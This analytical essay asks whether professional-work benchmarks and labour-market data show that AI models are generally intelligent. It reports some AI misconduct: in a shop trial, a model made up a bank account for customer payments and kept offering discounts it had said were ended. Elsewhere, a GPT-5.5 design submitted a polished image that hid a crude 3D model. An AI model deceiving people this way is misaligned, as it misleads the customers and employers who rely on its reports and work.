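The employee improves by learning the skills of the occupation, such as how to read a balance sheet, and by picking up local knowledge, such as which client always pays late, which column in the database is wrong, and what the boss means by "soon". A language model may start with more of the occupational skills than a new graduate. But training before release can't supply much of the local knowledge, because most of it isn't written down and some of it concerns things that haven't happened yet. A fixed model has to pick it up on the job and keep it outside its weights.

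### Single pieces of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, compared models with professionals on individual work products. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks that reflected their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation for a prospective client.

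Other professionals in the same occupation judged the results for 220 of the tasks. They compared the human's work with the model's, without labels, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original tests, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

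That 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. If a second, equally good professional had done the tasks and the judges had called the same share of ties, we would expect 43% wins and 14% ties, or 57%. So GPT-5.2 Pro did clearly better than we would expect from that professional. The judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time, but random disagreement alone would not produce so many more wins than losses.

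This is impressive evidence that models can replace workers on individual tasks, and it meets the professional standard. But the task requests include everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. It struggled to work out what the situation required, which people have to do in most jobs. The models in the original study also did best on tasks that take people under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

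How badly a model fails matters as well as how often. When GPT-5's work lost to a human's, other experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of comparisons, so under 2% of all its work was rated catastrophic. At that rate, someone who finished 200 such tasks a year would still produce up to three or four catastrophic failures. We would need the same ratings for the professionals' work to know how much worse that is than their rate.

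Someone also has to find the bad work before it does any harm. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed when a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time a professional spends reviewing, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time a professional needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it made the whole process only 1.12 times as fast.

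If w rose to 74%, the total would be about 219 minutes, still more than half the original time. Even a model that never failed would save only about 72% of the original time if someone reviewed every result in full. The estimate is somewhat unfair to models because it ignores the time managers spend checking people's work. But a firm that needs an experienced accountant to check the model's work has not fully replaced its accountants.

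### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests models on larger pieces of work. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, including product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements and data analysis. Freelancers had already been paid to complete most of them on platforms such as Upwork. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median was 11.5 hours and $200.

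The model gets the client's brief and the input files, and has to deliver finished work. Three evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) both give 16.1% for Fable 5, and *Import AI 464* dates the result to July. The difference between 15.8% and 16.1% is less than one project.

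Some of the increase came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft before submission. Better conditions can't explain the whole increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and added software. Fable 5 also scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same set-up, though with a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

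At that price, Fable 5 would be cheap if it usually succeeded, but it would have to attempt more than six projects on average to produce one acceptable result. If it used the full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. The client would still have to work out which result was acceptable.

Humans score 100% in this comparison by design, because their side consists of work that a professional had already finished and chosen to submit. A second freelancer given the same brief would surely fall short of the first one sometimes. A single freelancer is also the wrong comparison for judging Fable 5's general intelligence, because the model attempted jewellery design, animation and architecture, while each human attempted only their own speciality. An average adult who had to do all 240 projects would probably score close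 to zero.

So the RLI is good evidence that a fixed model from mid-2026 could not replace most freelancers in these trades, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks general intelligence.

### Time horizons and reliability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. It times skilled people on tasks that take from seconds to many hours, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

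A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can work alone. The model might finish such a task in 20 minutes or fail partway through.

Most employees who succeeded at only half their tasks would be dismissed. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% reliability to 70 minutes at 80%, but these figures may belong to an earlier model, since METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

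The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, k is about 0.59. The same curve would then put the 90% horizon at 18 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 19 seconds. We shouldn't take the last figure literally, because at that end of the curve a few faulty tasks can make a big difference. But the calculation does show how misleading the 50% horizon is as a guide to what an employer could hand over without checking.

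The comparison also depends on how well the people knew the work. METR's testers had relevant professional skills but were usually new to the particular code or problem. In 2025 METR had outside contractors fix issues in its own software, and they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes an outsider 12 hours would take the maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

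This is the local knowledge from the 26-week example. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that takes a newly hired programmer a day and a half, but a colleague might do the same work in a morning after years with the same code. The model might replace the new hire in their first week, but we can't tell from METR's figure whether it could replace the colleague.

### What single-task tests leave out

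GDPval and the RLI leave out much ordinary work for practical reasons. GDPval has no tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. The RLI excludes tutoring, which requires talking to a client, and project management, which requires a team. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. People doing this work make a change, wait for weeks and adjust, so it would be a particularly good test of whether a model can learn from the consequences of its actions.

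On both benchmarks the model receives one request, delivers one set of files, and starts from nothing on the next task. This suits a fixed model, because it is like repeating the first week of the 26-week example. The professionals have years of experience in their occupation, but they too work without knowledge of a particular office, so the tests leave out much of what makes a long-serving employee valuable.

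This is reasonable for freelance work, as Brand and Burnham note, because freelancers usually know little about the client beyond the brief. It is less realistic for office work. They contrast GDPval with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, where the model has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. These tasks take people only about two hours, but the best model in February 2026 scored 30%, far below the top score on GDPval. The irrelevant files probably explain only some of the difference, because the benchmark's developers also revised its tasks to make them harder for models.

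Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on all three benchmarks would suggest that models are useful assistants, and that people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. That seems right for the models they reviewed, but it doesn't show that people will keep doing the planning and checking. Those are tasks too, and the benchmarks hardly test them.

Adding up tasks can also give the wrong idea of what replacement would look like. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, points out in a chapter for the OECD that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of copying what people did. Cash machines, for example, don't greet customers or count out notes by hand. A model might make a job unnecessary without being able to do it, and so fail Nilsson's test even though nobody does the job any longer.

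### Lack of learning or other faults

Trials in which an AI runs a business for weeks or months come closer to testing whether it could do a person's job. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It had a note-taking tool because the full record would not have fitted in its context window.

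Anthropic reported that the model lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and let staff talk it into discounts. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic, the model agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

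The discounts may have been a failure to learn, or the model may have had the new policy in its notes and given way because a customer asked nicely. The invented account is easier to classify, because even an assistant who had never worked in a shop would know on the first morning not to make up the bank details. Business improved when newer models ran the shop later that year. Anthropic credited some of the improvement to making the model check prices and delivery times before it answered customers, which is a remedy for carelessness and required no new learning by the model.

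A more recent trial also went badly. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that an AI-managed shop in San Francisco had lost $62,000 in its first four months. It blamed the AI's poor judgement, which included failing to pay rent and approving staff leave without thinking. New shops often lose money, and without a similar shop under a human manager we can't tell how much of the loss was the AI's fault. If Huxiu's explanation is right, though, continual learning would not have been the main remedy, because a manager doesn't need months of experience to know that rent is due every month.

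Few of the RLI failures had much to do with remembering earlier work, either. In the original study, Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Many of the faults arose because the agent didn't look at its finished work and notice what was wrong, and the Center for AI Safety found that adding the critic agent improved results. One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs included an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An employer would consider this dishonest even from a person who was learning the job quickly.

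On the RLI, models' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the time a human would need increases. We would expect them to fall if the main problem were an inability to build up understanding over a long piece of work. Models fail at some work that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and take minutes to finish some work that would take a person hours. GDPval did find a decline with length, so the pattern depends on the kind of work. But neither benchmark has tasks that draw on months of earlier experience, so the RLI result can't show that lasting learning is unimportant in an ordinary job.

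A trial could separate these causes. Suppose a model does an accounts job for 26 weeks and makes a serious mistake in week 12. The tester could put it back in the same situation with the relevant lesson stated plainly in its context window. If it now gets the task right, it probably failed earlier because it hadn't retained the lesson. If it makes the same mistake, the cause lies in its reasoning, perception or judgement, and a better memory wouldn't help. The tester would have to repeat each case several times, since a model can succeed by luck.

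The trial would also need new human employees who receive the same induction, judges who don't know whose work they are marking, and a record of how many hours supervisors spend helping each side. One copy of the system should have its notes erased every week, to show how much the notes contribute. Such a trial would take half a year, and by then the developer would probably have released another model. The result would still hold for the model tested, but the employer could no longer be sure it applied to the model on sale.

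## Whether labour-market substitution bears on the judgement

Labour-market substitution is the replacement of paid human work by AI. Many people look for it in figures for employment, wages and hiring, and treat its presence or absence as evidence about general intelligence. Employers affect these figures when they decide whether to hire a person or buy software, and they make such decisions every day, while a controlled trial of one job takes months.

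### The argument from absence

The usual version of the argument is that if a generally intelligent model existed, employers would soon replace many workers with it, and since they have replaced few, no such model exists.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that many AI forecasters read, offered to bet on the first premise. Someone had defined AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and had given it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. The commenter replied that employment in those fields should then be collapsing by the end of 2027. Under the proposed bet, the forecaster would win $3,000 if employment was collapsing by then and lose $1,000 if it wasn't.

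Those odds are fair to the forecaster only if AGI is certain to cause employment to collapse by the deadline. If there is an even chance that the collapse would come after the deadline, the forecaster wins only 12.5% of the time and loses $500 on average (0.125 × 3,000 − 0.875 × 1,000). So the forecaster could sensibly refuse the bet and still stand by the forecast.

People who run AI companies have made the first premise look natural. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as expecting AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Others have since retreated from such predictions. The computer scientist Cal Newport reports that Sam Altman is now "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Dario Amodei expects AI to replace large parts of jobs rather than whole jobs.

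The best case for the argument is that employers test a model on real work. A benchmark covers the tasks its designers thought of, while a job also includes tasks that nobody wrote down. Developers can train a model for a benchmark, but they can't train it for the particular problems of every office. Employers also lose money if they overestimate or underestimate a model. If a model could do an accountant's job for a tenth of the pay, the first firm to notice could undercut its rivals. The fact that so many employers keep their accountants is therefore harder to dismiss than another poor test score.

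### How many workers AI has replaced

The second premise holds up well for the economy as a whole. The economist Luis Garicano writes in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off* that US unemployment is 4.1%. That is half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999. DT Next's *Broken Doomsday*, another printing of his article, puts unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.2%, compared with an average of 4.6% over the past 30 years.

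The unemployment rate doesn't count people who lose a job to AI and find another one, so figures for particular occupations are more informative. Garicano reports that automated systems cut US customer service roles by 130,000 in the year to May 2025, although total employment in the 18 occupations most exposed to AI (those with many tasks that AI can do or help with) fell by only 0.2%. Between May 2022 and May 2025, the number of computer programmers, who write code, fell by 30%, while the number of software developers, who also work out what users need, rose by 10%. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had taken over part of a job. But the period starts six months before ChatGPT's release, and some employers may have just changed people's job titles.

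Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) quotes the economist Noah Smith saying it is "extremely hard" to identify any occupation that AI has made obsolete so far. In his September 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Smith cites a survey of firms. Among those using AI, 44% said it supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. Most firms reported no change in total employment, and more reported an increase than a decrease.

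The 10% is a share of firms, not of work, so a firm that automated one weekly report counts as much as one that automated its whole call centre. Smith also cites research by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who found that companies tend to hire people when they adopt more AI. A growing company has more money for AI and more need for staff, so this correlation doesn't establish that AI creates jobs. It still counts somewhat against the view that firms are buying AI mainly to replace people.

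The tightest estimate comes from a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, quoted in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots by then, and workers had taken on new tasks such as checking the output. But the models that did best on the Remote Labor Index came out well after that, so the study is weak evidence about what models could do in 2026.

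### The young workers who were not hired

The main exception is workers at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, use records from ADP, a US payroll company, and divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

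Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. The declines among young workers seem to come more from reduced hiring than from dismissals, and they are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

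Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Some evidence suggests that it did. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet determine the cause.

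Other researchers disagree about both the pattern and its cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that several have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and Britain, starting in 2022. But a Brookings review cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations were already falling faster than others before ChatGPT appeared. It also cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found in a smaller government survey that unemployment had risen less among exposed workers. Timing also weakens a related claim about recent graduates. According to Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on the economics of AI* (2025), Martha Gimbel of The Budget Lab pointed out that most of the fall in graduates' advantage over other workers came before generative AI.

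Even if AI caused the whole 19%, we could not infer that a model can do a junior's job but not a senior's. A firm that needs fewer people usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, so young applicants lose out whichever tasks the AI has taken over. The AI could be doing the junior's work, or helping a senior do the work of two.

A newer finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues bears more directly on fixed models. They separate codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. A fixed model would produce this pattern if it had learned the textbook material in training but couldn't accumulate experience on the job.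 Other causes would produce it too, such as a general preference for experienced staff when firms are nervous. The pattern is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than the 26-week trial with and without notes would be.

### Slow diffusion

The argument from absence also depends on its first premise, that employers would soon replace many workers if a generally intelligent model existed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this premise in an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They imagine a much better version of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, that can find any web page and run any code it needs, but can acquire new skills only through an update to its training. It would be superhuman at chess, for instance, because it would download a chess program. They think this system, which is a fixed model, would arguably be AGI by many definitions, but would fail badly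 at many real tasks, and that its economic effects would take decades.

Electricity, computing and the internet all spread slowly because other things had to change first. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small ones. With AI, companies have to develop usable products, train staff and reorganise departments, and governments have to settle the law. Meanwhile, people move to tasks that AI can't yet do, so a model that outperforms them at their current work may not outperform them at the work they do later.

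One objection to the comparison with electricity is that a generally intelligent system could do some of the complementary work itself, such as writing the software that connects it to the firm's records, whereas electricity could not redesign the factory. Steven Byrnes's standard strengthens this objection. On his view, a model isn't AGI if fitting it into an accounts department takes a research project, so slow diffusion becomes evidence for the sceptic's conclusion.

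But even a very capable new employee needs access to systems, a manager's trust and permission to sign things, and cannot quickly change employment law. Some delay in replacing workers is therefore compatible with any definition of AGI, but a delay of decades is much easier to explain for Narayanan and Kapoor's imagined model than for Byrnes's. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allows that AI able to improve itself might change the overall picture.

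### Companies compete with companies

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a different reason for doubting the premise. Workers compete as members of organisations, so a model that is better than the average person may still lose to a good team.

Their example has 14 people making a product that needs both coding and writing. Six coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, six writers have the reverse, and two coordinators have 1 in both but are good at helping others to work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

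competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

The harmonic mean is low if either skill is weak. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a harmonic mean of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill, so its harmonic mean is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain mosaic intelligence.

They then add "minimal AGI", an AI that matches the average person's competence and coordination when working alone and that anyone can copy at a cost of 1 unit. By their formula, each copy produces about 5 units of output in a firm of the best size, while each person in a balanced team of six produces 13.8. All 14 people therefore keep their jobs after minimal AGI arrives, but the extra output lowers prices, so the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30.

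What causes upheaval in the model is coordination, which determines how well output per worker holds up as a firm grows. If c is the average coordination score of a firm's members, its best size is

1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

Most people in the example have a score of 0.75, so their best firm size is six. At 0.9 it would be about 16, and at 0.99 it would be 174. With a score above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker, and in a large enough market one giant AI firm takes over.

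Employment can change suddenly as an AI improves. In a variant where people require higher pay to work, Imas and colleagues hold the AI's skills at 4 and raise only its coordination. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the coordination score nears 0.85, and then all twelve lose them. Anyone who had taken the steady employment as proof that the AI was weak would have had no warning of the job losses.

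They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed 41% to 87% of their tasks because the agents lost context, had conflicting aims and checked work poorly, so coordination is a weakness at present. There is also some evidence for mosaic intelligence. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that they tested 100 people in six subjects and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

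Counting coordination as part of general intelligence doesn't successfully defend the premise, since minimal AGI in the example coordinates as well as the average person and still displaces nobody. A stronger reply is that the example includes only one type of machine, whose copies all share the same strengths and weaknesses, whereas a real firm can rent several AI models and combine them much as it combines people. Imas and colleagues also say that their scenarios are not forecasts. The example shows that AGI and steady employment can coexist under some assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit the real economy.

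Their account does suggest looking at pay, since Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. So far the evidence doesn't support that order. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes mainly in employment, with little change in base pay, and the Danish study found no change in either. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and employers rarely cut it, so the prediction may still be right.

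### Scarce computers, cost and the law

Comparative advantage could also keep people employed alongside a model that is better than they are at everything. Suppose an hour of AI time produces $1,000 worth of drug design or $100 worth of bookkeeping, and a person produces $30 worth of bookkeeping in an hour. If there are only enough chips for the drug design, moving an hour of AI time to bookkeeping gains $100 and loses $1,000. The firm is better off keeping the AI on drug design and paying a person up to $30 an hour to do the bookkeeping.

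Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* explains that this depends on a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as a shortage of computing power or of energy for data centres. If anyone could rent AI time for $1 an hour, the AI would do the person's hour of bookkeeping for 30 cents, and hardly anyone would work for less. In *When Will They Take Our Jobs?*, the blogger thezvi thinks people may keep a lot of employment for 10 to 20 years, but finds it implausible that this would last indefinitely if AI and the supply of computing power kept improving.

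Comparative advantage protects employment overall, but not particular jobs. If a scarce model took over the most valuable work, such as drug design, drug designers would have to take other jobs, such as bookkeeping. Steady unemployment would then be unsurprising, but we should see many people changing occupations. Smith's difficulty in finding a single obsolete occupation is therefore better evidence for the argument from absence than the 4.1% unemployment rate.

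A simpler objection is that substitution also depends on cost. A perfect simulation of an accountant's brain would be as intelligent as the accountant, but it would not replace accountants if it cost $10,000 an hour to run. Current models are cheap to run by comparison, and most of the expense of using one can be in checking its work. If an employer rejects a model because someone has to check every page, we learn that it is unreliable, but a rejection over running costs is no evidence about its intelligence.

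Liability and regulation keep people in some jobs whatever a model can do. Garicano thinks the hardest jobs to automate are those in which a person has to be accountable for the result. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that AI could invent any number of cancer drugs and each would still need years of clinical trials. The law doesn't require a human translator for most texts, yet he says in the same interview that the amount of work for translators hadn't dropped. Neither cost nor regulation explains that well, so translation is a better test case than medicine. However, cheap translation may have led people to translate more and pay someone to check it.

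Garicano's explanation is that most jobs are messy. A family doctor can't hand diagnosis over to a machine, because she needs to understand the diagnosis to explain it, get the patient's agreement and direct the treatment. This is a good reason to expect that a model that diagnoses well but does the rest of the job badly will replace few doctors. A generally intelligent model could presumably do the rest too, including the explaining and persuading. So if messiness is why doctors keep their jobs, the argument from absence is partly right, because the model can't do some of the work.

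### How the weight of absence grows with time

These objections make it less surprising that a generally intelligent model would have replaced few workers, but how much less depends on how long employers have had it. We can make this precise with Bayes' rule, by comparing how likely it is that the model would have replaced so few workers if it is an AGI with how likely that is if it isn't.

Suppose we start at even odds. With invented figures, little displacement after one year has a probability of 0.7 if AGI exists, because employers are slow, and 0.95 if it doesn't. The probability of AGI becomes

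(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42%

One year of little displacement is only weak evidence against AGI. Ten years of it would be much more surprising if AGI had existed all along. If the probability of seeing so little displacement over ten years is 0.1 with AGI and 0.9 without it, the probability that AGI exists falls to 10%. We apply these figures to the original odds, not to the 42%, because they cover the whole decade.

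| Probability of AGI at the start | After one year of little displacement | After ten years of little displacement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 42% | 10% |
| 90% | 87% | 50% |

Someone who began at 90% would still be undecided after ten years. The figures also depend on which kind of AGI we mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades, so they might give little displacement a probability of 0.6 after ten years even with AGI. Ten years of little displacement would then lower a starting probability of 50% only to 40%. For a system that could join a firm like a new graduate, one might put the probability of little displacement after one year at 0.2 instead of 0.7. One such year would then lower 50% to 17%.

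The ADP data stop in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the data can't be evidence about whether Astra is generally intelligent. OpenAI will also have replaced Astra long before ten years have passed. The argument from absence is strong only over periods longer than any one set of weights stays in use. It may eventually support conclusions about a series of models, but it is very weak for any single model.

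### From displacement to general intelligence

Displacing many workers would not show that an AI is generally intelligent, because narrow machines have done the same. In nineteenth-century Britain, power looms put most handloom weavers out of work, though the looms could only weave. Automatic exchanges later replaced telephone operators, and push-button controls replaced lift attendants.

A machine can displace many workers by doing one task cheaply, so the number of jobs lost is a poor measure of generality. For example, a model that displaced fifty people in fifty unrelated occupations would be better evidence of general intelligence than a loom that displaced half a million weavers.

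Computers have displaced typists, filing clerks and typesetters, but with a different program for each job, so displacing workers in a variety of jobs isn't enough to show general intelligence either. Nilsson asked for educable systems for the same reason. The evidence would be strong if one set of weights took over many unrelated jobs after no more instruction than a new employee gets, and later took over jobs that didn't exist when it was trained. The model's breadth and the ease of teaching it would then be the evidence, and a tester could observe both without the model replacing any workers.

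Firms also cut staff for reasons that have little to do with what a model can do today. Infobae reports that Microsoft offered voluntary departures to 60,000 employees, a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that the offer was for people who didn't want to switch to directing AI agents, as those who stayed would do, and that the aim was not to replace posts one by one. A count of jobs that AI can do would therefore include some people who simply preferred to leave if it included these departures.

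Displacement is evidence of general intelligence only when we know what displaced the workers and how. We know neither for the 19% employment gap in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' Canaries paper. The gap covers many occupations, unlike displacement by a loom, but the payroll records don't show which models the employers used or how much of the work those models did.

### Whether economic definitions change the subject

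OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, and if that definition is right, economic evidence seems relevant almost automatically. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that such definitions turn a question about cognition into one about commerce. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, which is different from the ability to do a large share of useful work.

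In the same essay, they use weak economic results as evidence against AGI because they find them hard to reconcile with general intelligence. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues can consistently deny that general intelligence consists of earning money and still expect generally intelligent systems to earn some, just as doctors can treat a fever as a sign of infection without defining infection as fever. But they need the first premise of the argument from absence, and they don't defend it against slow diffusion or any of the other objections. Acemoglu's figure is also a projection, so it can't count as an observation that AI has disappointed.

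Their objection is stronger for fixed models than they claim. Suppose a model can do a bookkeeper's work but costs slightly more than a bookkeeper. The price of electricity then halves, and by the end of the year employers have replaced most bookkeepers. The model's weights and abilities have not changed. If general intelligence were defined by actual replacement, the model would have become more intelligent because electricity became cheaper.

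OpenAI's definition avoids the worst of this because it requires outperforming people at work, not replacing them. Rebecca Johnson's objection still applies, because what counts as economically valuable can change while the model stays the same.

Forecasters can reasonably answer that they care about AGI because of what it might do to jobs, growth and power. A definition that ignored these effects could be philosophically correct but useless to a government planning unemployment benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the term matters because of AGI's presumed effects, but they say it has to be defined by a system's own properties, which are only loosely linked to those effects. Imas and colleagues show how loose the link can be with a minimal AGI that lowers everyone's pay but puts nobody out of work.

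Forecasters can make predictions about jobs without deciding whether the AI affecting them is generally intelligent. The bet on Astral Codex Ten, for example, would have worked as a bet about knowledge-work employment at the end of 2027, with an agreed statistic and threshold.
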